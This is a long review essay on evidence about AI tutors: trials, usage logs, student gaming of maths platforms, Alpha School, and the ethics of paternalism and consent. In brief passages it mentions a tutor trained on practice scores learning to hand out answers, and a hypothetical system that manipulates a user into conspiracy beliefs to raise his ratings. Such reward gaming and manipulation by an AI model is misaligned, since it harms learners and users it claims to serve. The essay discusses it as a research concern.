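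Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the effects are implausibly large given how few students used the chatbot. Only about 15% of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Suppose it affected only the students who used it. To lower the average grade of all students with access by 0.29 SD, it would have had to lower the users' grades by

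0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

A fall of that size would move an average student to roughly the bottom 3% of the class. By the same reasoning, the users' participation would have had to fall by about 6 SD, which isn't credible.

If the effects are real, they must therefore have reached students who never used the chatbot. Students might have taken the official AI tool as a sign that AI was welcome in the course and turned to ChatGPT, or instructors who had the tool might have taught differently. Liu, Sweet and colleagues say that readers should interpret the results in light of the wider AI environment. But a chance difference between two small groups of instructors could alone explain the results.

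The trial is also a poor test of tutoring. Instructors could switch the chatbot from its default mode, which answers directly, to one that guides students towards an answer, but Bartanen points out that only two instructors had the guiding mode on at the end of the term.

### Disengagement or substitution

In the same-course comparison, students with access to the chatbot viewed fewer pages on the course website (−0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD). This doesn't necessarily mean that they worked less. A student who asks the chatbot when the exam is doesn't need to look it up, so some of the drop could be harmless.

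The larger fall, in participation, is harder to explain that way. The measure counts discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes, and asking a chatbot a question doesn't replace any of these. Liu, Sweet and colleagues reasonably see this fall as a warning sign. However, the count also depends on how much an instructor puts online. If an instructor moved quizzes from online to paper, the count would fall even if students did just as much work.

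About 85% of the students with access to Maryland's chatbot never opened it, so they can't have used it in place of the course website. Some may have replaced the website with ChatGPT, but the trial has no record of that or of time spent with a book.

Students who did use the chatbot mostly wanted quick help. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. As in the fractions experiment, students chose whether to use the chatbot, so it may not have caused this difference.

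A course chatbot can also increase participation. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues tested one that sent messages to students in large undergraduate courses. It raised final grades and led more students to use academic support such as tutoring. The chatbot was an older type that didn't generate its own text. Its main differences from Maryland's were that it contacted students first, much like a language app's reminders, and referred them to people for help.

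### Reading with a tutor at hand

In Berlin, Fischer and colleagues had students study an economics text for 25 minutes and then take a test without the text or AI. Students who had an AI tutor throughout the session scored 0.34 SD higher than students who had only the text. Students who got the tutor after ten minutes scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

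Fischer and colleagues predicted that the delay would help because it forced students to read first. The students also thought it best to read for about 15 to 17 minutes before asking questions. Yet those who could ask from the start did best, although their lead over the delayed group could be due to chance (p = 0.066). If the lead is real, a rule meant to keep students from relying on AI too early led them to learn somewhat less, even though most of them would have agreed with it.

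The paper's title says that the tutor didn't crowd out reading, which is partly an inference. Students with full access read for 5.7 minutes on average before their first question, and after that they had the text and the chat side by side. The researchers recorded when students asked questions (about six each, more often as time went on) but not how much they read in between. The test scores make it unlikely that students stopped reading altogether.

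These results seem to conflict with the fractions experiments, but the situations differed in two ways. The students in Berlin knew that they would be tested and would earn 25 cents for each correct answer, while the Prolific participants got the same pay whatever they did. The Berlin students' only task was also to learn the text, so the chatbot had no assignment to complete for them, whereas the chatbot in the fractions experiments could do all of the work. These differences suggest that a chatbot is riskier for homework than for revision, although nobody has yet compared the two directly.

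### Finishing a lesson

Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, measured whether pupils reached the end of a lesson. They recruited 2,440 secondary pupils in Belgium and randomly assigned the pupils within each class to one of three versions of an online module about income tax. One version used the usual course materials. Another had a generic chatbot that covered the principles of taxation but not the Belgian rules. The third had a tailored chatbot that covered the Belgian tax code and adapted to pupils' answers.

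Pupils with the tailored chatbot were 9.7 percentage points more likely to complete the module than pupils with the usual materials, while those with the generic chatbot were 5.0 points less likely. Completing the module meant submitting the test at the end, which about three-quarters of all pupils never did.

The paper's raw figures are inconsistent. Its text gives completion rates of 19.3% with the usual materials, 23.8% with the generic chatbot and 33.5% with the tailored one, which would mean that the generic chatbot helped. The first two numbers are probably swapped. If they are, the rate was 4.5 points lower with the generic chatbot than with the usual materials and 9.7 points higher with the tailored one, which matches the paper's simplest analysis. Another table implies higher rates for all three groups (29% with the usual materials, 23% with the generic chatbot and 39% with the tailored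 one), but the generic chatbot's is still the lowest.

The effect on learning was tiny. Offering pupils the tailored chatbot raised their immediate test scores by 0.036 SD in the results table (0.06 in the abstract), on the cautious assumption that pupils who didn't submit the test had learned nothing. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte found no clear effect on the whole group two months later.

A chatbot's design can therefore make pupils more or less persistent. A pupil who asks about her own country's tax bands and gets general principles has a good reason to stop. But the tailored chatbot differed in both content and adaptivity, so the trial can't show which kept pupils going. It also can't show whether they stayed out of interest or because the work had become easier to finish.

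### Advice on using the tutor

A university can also teach students to use the chatbot better without changing it. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built an assistant for an econometrics course in Chile and ran two experiments with about 300 students.

Before the midterm exam, a random third of the students received emails encouraging them to use the assistant. More of them tried it, but their grades didn't improve noticeably (0.05 SD). Before the final exam, Gallegos sent half the students, chosen afresh, three emails recommending that they use it to work through problems step by step, ask it for practice questions and feedback, and check the answers. Grades rose by about 0.2 SD, and the share who passed the exam rose by 13 percentage points from 65%. Among the business students, whose exam had both written and multiple-choice questions, only the written answers improved.

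Every student could use the assistant throughout, and 95% of those who didn't get the advice were already using some AI tool to study, so the second experiment tested the effect of advice rather than access. The advice may have worked partly by improving how students studied in general, since practice questions and checking are useful with or without AI. The experiments also involved different exams. The final mattered more to students, so they might have ignored the same advice before the midterm.

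This may be the most useful result of these trials for autonomy. Gallegos didn't restrict the students or take any decisions away from them. The emails supported their ability to direct their own learning, and they did better on an unaided exam. But nobody followed the students into their next course to see whether they still used AI this way without a reminder.

### Harm from answers and harm from metrics

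A chatbot that gives students answers satisfies them in the moment but deprives them of practice they need. A tutor designed to raise mastery scores could instead keep them practising until they reach the target, so that they learn the material but feel pushed. Withholding answers would prevent the first harm but might worsen the second, because students would have to do even more work they hadn't chosen.

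Most of these trials tested chatbots that give unrestricted answers. The chatbots in the fractions experiments and the open chatbot in Turkey gave answers when people asked for them, and Maryland's gave them by default. None was designed to raise a score or a streak. Any harm these trials found is therefore evidence against unrestricted answers, not against adaptive platforms such as MATHia.

The two kinds of harm overlap when a score counts work the learner did with help. In the fractions experiments, people with AI solved more of the practice problems, so a tutor trained to raise practice scores would probably learn to give answers, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor did. Giving answers would have lowered a score based on unaided work.

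Chung and colleagues' trial in Taipei comes closer to testing the second kind of harm, because their algorithm did optimize a score. The algorithm improved unaided exam results, but the trial didn't measure whether students felt pushed or wanted to continue programming.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) has a design that can separate the effect of AI help from the effect of requiring pupils to meet a learning metric. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, practised maths with or without AI help. The researchers also randomly assigned pupils to a version that required mastery before they moved on or to one that didn't, and tested everyone a week later. Pupils with AI help moved more slowly and attempted fewer questions, so a company that judged its tutor by the number of questions answered might have dropped the AI. To find out whether the mastery rule affects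 motivation as well as learning, researchers could add a free period and count how many pupils choose to do more maths.

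## Usage records, interviews and case reports from deployed tutors

Researchers running a trial can make sure that students spend time with a tutor, but in ordinary schools most students use learning software much less than its makers recommend. They may find it boring, or their teachers may have planned other work for the lesson.

### The five-percent problem

The "five-percent problem" gets its name from Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*, a 2024 article by Laurence Holt. Holt noticed that studies of maths programs often report gains only for pupils who used the program as recommended. Khan Academy's researchers, for instance, found an effect of 0.26 SD in a study of 99 school districts, but only for pupils who practised for at least 30 minutes a week. Just 4.7% of pupils did. If the others gained nothing, the average gain across all pupils would be

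0.047 × 0.26 ≈ 0.012 SD

which is too small for a school to notice. Even the 0.26 may be too high, because pupils who are keen on maths tend to practise more and might have improved anyway.

Low use of tutoring software in schools is a poor measure of what pupils would freely choose, because a teacher often decides when the laptops come out. Holt cites a Harvard study of DreamBox, a maths program, in which differences in use had more to do with teachers and schools than with pupils' preferences. An official told LA School Report that her district is trying to limit screen time and tells teachers that any intervention "has to come from a human teacher", so pupils there might rarely use the software even if they love it.

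High use is just as ambiguous. A pupil who practises for 30 minutes a week may enjoy it, or may do it only because a teacher checks.

### Required practice and optional help in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied a program that required pupils to practise maths but let them choose whether to talk to the AI tutor. Over two school years, they randomly assigned whole grades in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, to use Khan Academy during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which often included other maths software. Pupils using Khan Academy could also consult its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers.

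These pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week, and the program raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder emphasizes a larger figure, 0.14 SD, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. By either measure, the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

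Khanmigo may have added little because pupils rarely used it. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils to their exercise records. They found that 96% of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About 39% of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9% were off-task, including requests for jokes. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

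Barshay (2026) offers an explanation in its headline, *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. Some students do dislike being questioned. *The Motivation Ceiling*, a post by a researcher who studies AI feedback, quotes a student who told another chatbot that guides students, "Stop asking me questions and just tell me what to do next." A tutor that withholds answers to make students more independent can evidently feel like an obstacle to a student who wants to finish.

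Message records don't show whether a pupil who sends no message has given up or is practising independence by finding and fixing her own mistake.

Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default in January 2026, and the share of sessions with a message didn't detectably change, so the extra click probably wasn't what had kept pupils away. The organization has since redesigned the program to activate Khanmigo automatically during practice. This should produce more conversations, but pupils no longer make the decision to seek help themselves, which is part of self-regulated learning.

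Maximizing the number of chats may not be a good objective for developers. Among pupils using Khan Academy, those who mastered more skills each week improved more, but Oreopoulos and Low found no link between the number of chats and improvement after accounting for skills mastered. These results are correlations.

### A reading tutor with and without a human helper

In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), Robinson, Gormley and colleagues at Stanford University's SCALE Initiative tested an AI reading tutor with 355 elementary pupils in two districts. One district offered the tutor after school and the other during the school day, and both planned at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned some children to work alone and others to work in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading.

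Children working alone used the tutor for an average of 2.2 minutes a week after school and 5.2 minutes a week in class, including the 39% and 47%, respectively, who never used it. In the weeks when children did use it, they averaged 13 minutes after school and 26 minutes in class. Sessions that never took place would fit this pattern at least as well as boredom, since more children might have started and quickly stopped if boredom were the main problem.

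Human helpers increased children's use of the software by about one minute a week after school and 4.4 minutes a week in class, though the after-school increase could be due to chance. Use rose even though the helpers' sessions set aside only about half the time for the software. Reading scores didn't improve, and the helpers didn't significantly increase the share of children who ever logged on.

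In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson says the researchers don't know why so many children stayed away. Some may have found the tutor dull, but teachers may also have given children other work, which could have been just as useful. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* adds that some children may have preferred to ask a teacher.

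Among children working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. A company that surveyed only its active users would therefore hear little from the children who struggle most.

### Problems chosen by teachers

A larger share of pupils used Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor. Schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, made it available to 6,000 middle-school pupils in 2025–26, and teachers decided which problems to assign and to whom. Barshay reports that half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, but only 6% used the site for half an hour a week. So whether Goblins has a five-percent problem depends on how much use counts as enough.

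Pupils who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. More motivated pupils may have both practised more and learned more, so this doesn't show that Goblins caused the difference.

Jing Liu, who also led the Maryland trial, thinks pupils wanted to use Goblins because they could talk aloud to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. The simpler explanation is that their teachers assigned the work. The table compares use in these studies.

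| Tool | What prompted use | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy, Tennessee | Compulsory sessions | About 30 minutes a week |
| Khanmigo in those sessions | Mostly the pupil's own choice | Messages in 17% of sessions with a mistake (median pupil) |
| AI reading tutor | Scheduled sessions alone | 2 minutes a week after school, 5 in class |
| AI reading tutor | Scheduled sessions with a helper | 3 minutes a week after school, 10 in class |
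| Goblins, Arizona | Problems set by teachers | Half of pupils solved two problems a week |

Use was highest where adults organized it. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal make a similar case in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, using evidence from 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. They argue that software often fails because schools struggle to fit it into their routines, and they credit supervised use of Khan Academy with large learning gains.

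Teachers can get pupils to practise more without changing the software, but none of these records can show whether they practised out of interest, ambition or fear of a bad mark.

### Gaming the system

Pupils can also spend time on a tutor without thinking about the problems. Researchers call it "gaming the system" when pupils get through a program by exploiting its hints or feedback. They might request hints until one contains the answer, or click each option until the program accepts one.

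Holt describes a seventh-grader who did the latter. The program had asked her to isolate a variable "using the principles of equivalency and inverse operations". When Stacy Marple, a researcher who was watching, asked whether she knew what the question meant, the girl replied, "Umm, not really." The program gave her no way to look up the words. She would appear to be avoiding effort in a log of her clicks, but she may have had no better option.

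In another classroom, few pupils watched the videos that explained difficult ideas. The program counted a video as a hint and deducted points, and a low score could mean repeating the whole problem set. These pupils avoided hints to protect their scores instead of hunting for them, but in both classrooms the program's rules drew attention away from the maths. Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase a similar message to Khanmigo, in which a pupil asks for the answer because "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again". We can't tell from a few anecdotes how common such behaviour is.

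### Faster answers to word problems

Chatbots have made it much easier to get credit without doing the work. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an adaptive maths platform. ALEKS didn't add a generative AI tutor in that time, so students had to go elsewhere for a chatbot's help, and the logs don't record when they did.

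The researchers addressed this by comparing two types of problem. A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students had become more able or the platform quicker to use, the time spent on both types should have fallen. If chatbots were responsible, it should have fallen mainly for word problems.

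Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. The decline doesn't seem to predate ChatGPT, because older students had previously been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at a college placement test that some students take under supervision and others alone. The table shows how results on word problems changed relative to those on graph problems over the same number of quarters.

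| Measure | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No detectable change | −11.6% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For a student who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of answering correctly, that chance falls to about 53% in the supervised result and rises to about 74% in the unsupervised one. A change in the curriculum or in students' ability would be unlikely to push the results in opposite directions. Students who use AI when nobody is watching, and learn less as a result, would produce this pattern.

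The evidence on time is stronger than the evidence on knowledge. The supervised result for correct answers comes from 6,698 responses, and its confidence interval ranges from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Those data begin in mid-2020, so the period before ChatGPT was short and overlapped with the pandemic. The learning records and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, so the study can't track whether a student who copied answers later failed questions. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The comparison will also become less useful as AI agents that can operate a browser learn to handle the graph problems.

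The immediate danger for an adaptive platform is that it credits students with skills they don't have and then gives them work they aren't ready for. This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the student optimizes the metric. The platform's targets didn't necessarily make students lose interest in maths. Someone who pastes in a problem may be bored or short of time, or may never have wanted to take the course.

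### Students who felt disconnected from their work

Interviews can supply some of the missing reasons. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada who spent a semester designing and building a web application in teams. The course encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed the students three times and held focus groups with eight of the teams.

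Some students began enthusiastically, but many didn't know the programming tools and felt rushed. They let AI write code they couldn't follow, and when it broke they asked AI to fix it. One said that "prompting for four months is, like, pointless". Another had stopped caring and took no pride in the work, and a third said making the software "felt kind of empty".

Some of these students lost interest as well as understanding, even though nobody forced them to hand over so much to the chatbot. This complicates the idea that a chatbot harms learners' skills but leaves their interest intact. Using self-determination theory, Cassee and colleagues interpret this as the result of deadlines outside the students' control, which reduced their sense of autonomy, and of working beside an AI that seemed to know more than they did, which reduced their sense of competence.

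Other students kept control of their work, often because they already knew the tools. Others regained it during the semester, after instructors eased deadlines and taught a session on working with AI. One student reported relying on AI less because a lighter workload left time for research. This help, like the advice Gallegos emailed to students in Chile, left decisions about AI to the students.

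The study can't show how many students felt empty, and Cassee and colleagues deliberately didn't count. People in a focus group also influence one another, and several of the bleakest remarks were replies agreeing with someone else. Some students found the project itself purposeless, which could have reduced their motivation even without AI. The tools were general coding assistants, so the study is evidence about heavy reliance on AI rather than about mastery scores or streaks.

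Still, the students' own words revealed something that the researchers' fixed-choice survey questions had missed.

### Alpha School

Alpha School, a fast-growing American chain of private schools, uses AI software to teach subjects such as reading and maths. The school claims that pupils can "crush academics" in two hours a day, as reported in *Texas Rejected an AI-Driven School's Bid to Open a Charter* (Churchill, 2026). *The Motivation Ceiling* describes the school as built around extrinsic rewards for this work. As described, Alpha comes close to the situation that cognitive evaluation theory warns about, with software, ambitious targets and rewards for both interesting and dull work.

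*Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports internal data showing that 42% of pupils met the school's "2x learning" goal in maths and reading. Taken literally, the goal means learning twice as fast as usual, so a pupil who learned one and a half times as fast would still miss it. The figure is a reason to doubt the school's promise, but it doesn't show that pupils learned little or felt pressured. But a school that advertises a goal like this puts its staff in a position like that of the teachers in Flink and colleagues' experiment, who had to get results.

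WIRED investigated Alpha School in October 2025 under a headline about parents who "wanted out". *Five Stories Buried in WIRED's Bombshell Alpha School Investigation* (Underwood, 2025) quotes the software company IXL, which told WIRED that it had closed Alpha's account for violating its terms of service and that it doesn't recommend its product as a replacement for "trained, caring teachers". IXL's statement gives one side of a commercial dispute. Satisfied families have less reason to talk to a reporter, so the parents' complaints could show at most that the model can go wrong for some families.

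Randolph reports in *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that researchers consider the science behind Alpha School's model far from settled. The Texas education board rejected Alpha's application to open a charter school in 2025, but most of its private campuses there are now eligible for the state's voucher program. Alpha didn't have to show that its model would help students succeed, which a spokesperson for the program said "wasn't relevant."

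Arshad reports that about 2,600 public-school pupils now also use Alpha's software. Unlike the families who pay for Alpha, these pupils may not have chosen its methods, so even good results at the private campuses would be weak evidence of how they will respond.

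## A learner's long-term interests and who may decide them

Adults probably chose Alpha's software for the public-school pupils who now use it, as they choose most of what children do at school. Whether they chose well depends partly on the evidence and partly on what a tutor ought to do for a child, which people can disagree about even when they agree on the evidence.

Suppose the twelve-year-old practising fractions has half an hour left on Thursday evening. She is tired and wants easy problems, because they would turn one more ring green. On Sunday she told her father she wanted to get better at fractions with different denominators, which she finds hard, because she would like to be an engineer. She also loves drawing, and any extra maths leaves her less time for it.

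### Four accounts of what a tutor should serve

A tutor could serve what the student wants now, which is a few easy problems and then her sketchbook. She knows how tired she is, and the tutor doesn't. Her childhood is also part of her life, so a miserable evening matters even if it helps her when she is twenty. Serving her present wants also protects her from anyone who claims to know her real interests and has something to sell. But a tutor that did this would give the answer to any student who asked, and the pupils in Turkey who practised with an open chatbot did worse once they lost access to it.

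Alternatively, the tutor could serve what she would endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes a person's short-term wants from her practical goals, her sense of who she is, and her values. These can conflict, as the green ring and the engineering career do on Thursday. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to act in ways that a person would still support when she looks back. A tutor could then refuse a passing wish without imposing anyone else's values, and on Thursday it would offer her different denominators. But she is twelve and has barely begun to reflect on engineering, so someone has to guess what she would conclude, and she might conclude that drawing matters more.

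An account based on later achievement and opportunity avoids that guess, because many courses and jobs require maths whatever she ends up wanting. Exams can also measure whether she has learned it. On this account, the tutor would assign fractions with different denominators, and add another half-hour if the extra practice worked. But the account has no obvious stopping point, since the tutor would keep taking time from her drawing as long as more maths improved her prospects at all.

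In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a fourth account, arguing that children have a right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that he thought children hold some adult rights "in trust" until they can use them. A baby can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her right to walk later. Adults protect these rights as trustees, partly against the child herself. A girl who gives up maths at twelve closes off engineering before she can judge what she is losing, so the tutor should get her through fractions with different denominators. It should also leave her time to draw and give her practice in planning her own work, since she will need to choose among the options it keeps open.

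Nobody can keep every option open, because time spent on maths can't be spent on the violin. Feinberg would use the child's own natural tendencies to choose among the options, but a maths tutor has data only on how she does at maths. Other philosophers doubt that a right to an open future exists. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, argues that whatever is justified in such claims follows from the child's interests or from rights that few people dispute. If so, her future ability to choose is one interest among several, and a tutor has to weigh it against a pleasant evening and a good exam result. The right is also more familiar from debates about cloning and genetic selection. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* reports that even in those debates, philosophers disagree about how an intervention would threaten it.

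### Why behaviour is weak evidence of interest

Developers mostly have to infer a learner's interests from what she does. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl because the guest evidently loves crisps, even though the guest might be hoping that someone takes it away.

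Their model gives each user two selves, one impulsive and one that thinks ahead. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the forward-looking self still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the item draws the impulsive self on to the next one regardless. An item is worth *v* on average while the forward-looking self wants it and nothing afterwards, and the user could always get *W* by doing something else. If she uses the platform at all, then on average:

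items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she consumes after she would rather have stopped. Suppose a maths exercise is worth 2 to her and the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1. The table compares three versions of an app.

| Version | *q* | *p* | Exercises per session | Net benefit |
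|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

Both changes double the number of exercises, so a company that counted exercises couldn't tell them apart. If the company made the third version any harder to put down, the learner would be better off without the app, and in the model she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the impulsive pull changes, the level that maximizes use leaves the user with no net benefit, even though the company in their model wants only to make users happy. When pull and quality rise together, use can be a good guide to the user's benefit up to a point and a bad one after that.

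The model gives priority to what the forward-looking self wants, which is a value judgement. It also assumes that the user can stay away, which a pupil in a maths lesson can't do. Learners using educational software often feel an impulse to stop too early, so a company can misread short sessions as well as long ones.

A user could try to teach the algorithm what she really wants, but few twelve-year-olds would have the discipline to keep this up. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who benefits from calm music while she works but listens for longer when the platform plays something else. Suppose she listens to the other music three times as long, and she always accepts calm music when the platform offers it. She would have to accept the other music less than a third of the time before the platform gained more listening time by offering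 calm music. This gets harder if many other users have the opposite tastes.

### Preferences that the tutor changes

A tutor that a student uses for a year may also change what she wants. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a person's next request to an AI may partly reflect its previous replies. A student's repeated choices can therefore reflect a preference she already had, the tutor's influence, or both.

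Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why this makes a tutor hard to judge. In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he rates each later one at +100. If the system's objective is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him pays off by the third theory:

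−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

The same arithmetic describes both a tutor that gives a girl who wants to understand fractions a taste for collecting rings and a good teacher whose pupil hates poetry in September and loves it by spring. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story can make the influence seem desirable even when the mathematics is identical. Ratings alone therefore can't distinguish education from manipulation. People also need a view about which changes are good or how they should happen, for instance through reasons the pupil could examine and reject.

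Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count and find a flaw in each. The table applies each answer to a pupil.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The tutor gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | The tutor gains from any persuasion that works |
| Hers at the start | The tutor may hold her to early wishes that later make her miserable |
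| Hers as it would have developed without the tutor | The tutor can't help her develop better aims than she would have had anyway |
| Hers at each moment, provided the tutor doesn't alter how her preferences develop | The tutor may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers about the next moment only | The tutor is less capable and may still manipulate her, as clickbait does |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
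| That of every self she could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the tutor | If those selves disagree, the tutor may have to do nothing |

A rule against all influence would make no sense for a tutor. Carroll and colleagues say the main value of systems such as educational assistants may lie in changing people for the better. They also note that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose judgement counts.

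This is a problem for the account based on reflection. Kanwal and Tran test endorsement against the person's final preferences, which the tutor may have shaped. They also cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it. If the girl spends five years on extra maths, she may be glad of it at seventeen partly because of the time she put in. Kanwal and Tran therefore make endorsement only one of several requirements, along with limits on manipulation.

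*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a related danger, in which users gradually adopt a system's objectives as their own wishes. A company might then truthfully report that its tutor gives learners what they want. Value capture could produce the same result without anyone intending it.

### Paternalism for children and adults

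Paternalism means limiting someone's choices for their own good. Schools do this routinely. The law requires children to be educated, and teachers decide when they study fractions. If limiting a student's choices were wrong in itself, school timetables would be wrong too. A tutoring program that picks a student's next problem may constrain her no more than a textbook with a fixed order. But compulsory schooling doesn't justify every additional pressure, and an alert at nine in the evening about her streak of daily practice needs a separate justification.

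The usual defence of constraining children's choices is that they can't yet choose well. Brod distinguishes between having choices and having the capacity to choose well; a tutor can offer thirty skills to a child who has no idea how to pick one. *Agency in Educational Technology* (Brod, Kucirkova and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which control over study began to help children's memory at about age six and helped more as they moved through elementary school. A twelve-year-old therefore probably has some of this capacity, and a constraint that suits a six-year-old may be too strict for her.

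Brod and colleagues propose that software should give learners more control as their knowledge and self-regulation improve. They describe a design by Gemma Corbalan and colleagues in which the tutor shortlists tasks, the learner picks one, and more advanced learners get longer shortlists. In early results, learners did better with this kind of shared control than when the system made every choice. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* cites a study of a learning game in which students with moderate agency learned more than those with none or a lot.

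Children's incapacity to choose for themselves is also a limited justification for letting a tutor choose, because a tutor that always chooses for them could prolong that incapacity. Adults who constrain a child for this reason should have a plan for stopping.

Anyone who constrains a learner's choices should have evidence that the constraint helps. The trials of adaptive sequencing provide some evidence for letting software pick problems, at least for beginners, but none for using streaks.

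Deception is a harder case. Brod and colleagues cite experiments in which people remembered material better when they falsely believed that they controlled what they studied. A tutor could use this by offering fake choices, and the girl might learn more and feel freer. Someone who cares only about her achievement has no reason to object, but someone who cares about her future capacity to choose does, because the girl gets no practice in choosing and forms a false idea of how well she does it.

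An adult who is new to Spanish may pick exercises as badly as a child would, but unlike the child, he can decide whether to let a tutor choose them, as he might decide to hire a coach. His agreement then justifies the tutor's limits on his choices, and the company can't replace that agreement with its own opinion of what is good for him.

Even when an adult has agreed to a restriction, it can be unclear which of his wishes to follow. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. Similarly, a learner could ask an app to lock his games until he has done a lesson, then want to play at midnight without doing the lesson. One solution is for him to decide in advance how he can cancel the restriction, perhaps with a day's notice, so that his earlier plan carries weight but doesn't bind him permanently.

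### Dividing authority over a child's tutor

Different people have the best claim to different decisions about the girl's tutor. She knows when she is bored, confused or tired, so she has a strong claim to decide when to end a session at home and which of several suitable problems to try. Her teacher knows the subject and can compare her with other pupils, but a teacher who is accountable for test scores may push too hard, as the pressured teachers in Flink and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

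Her parents have known her longest and usually care about her most, but their authority has limits. Peter Vallentyne argues in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) that parents have significantly fewer rights over their children than people generally think, because those rights depend on serving the child's interests. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to end their children's schooling after eighth grade. Feinberg thought an impartial court should aim to send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. For the same reason, a trustee might object to parents who want two hours of drill every night.

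The state can protect every child, including those whose parents and schools don't, but it is too remote to decide what a particular child should do from day to day. The vendor knows the software best and holds the most data about the child, but it has the weakest claim to decide what her interests are, because nobody made it her trustee and it may earn more when she uses the product more.

Azimi argues in *Who Designs the Designer?* that AI vendors alone now decide what a system treats as true about a student. Azimi proposes that the teacher set the goals and limits, and that the student help decide how to reach those goals and have a say in the record the system keeps about her. This division fits the evidence on capacity fairly well, since a twelve-year-old can better judge how she works than which maths she will need at twenty.

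### Consent when the school also gives the grades

Asking the girl to agree isn't enough. Azimi cites Recital 43 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for the principle that consent under a clear imbalance of power is not freely given. The school that runs the tutor also marks her work, so she may click "I agree" because she fears the consequences of refusing. Azimi concludes that refusal must carry no academic penalty. In practice, the school would have to offer another way to do the same work for the same credit.

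The recital concerns consent to the use of personal data, not consent to being taught in a particular way. The GDPR allows organizations to use personal data on grounds other than consent, such as a public body's official tasks. A school that can't rely on a pupil's consent may therefore be able to use her data without it, and her protection then depends on whoever writes the rules. Azimi wants the EU to set those rules and independent experts to certify that such systems are safe and educationally sound.

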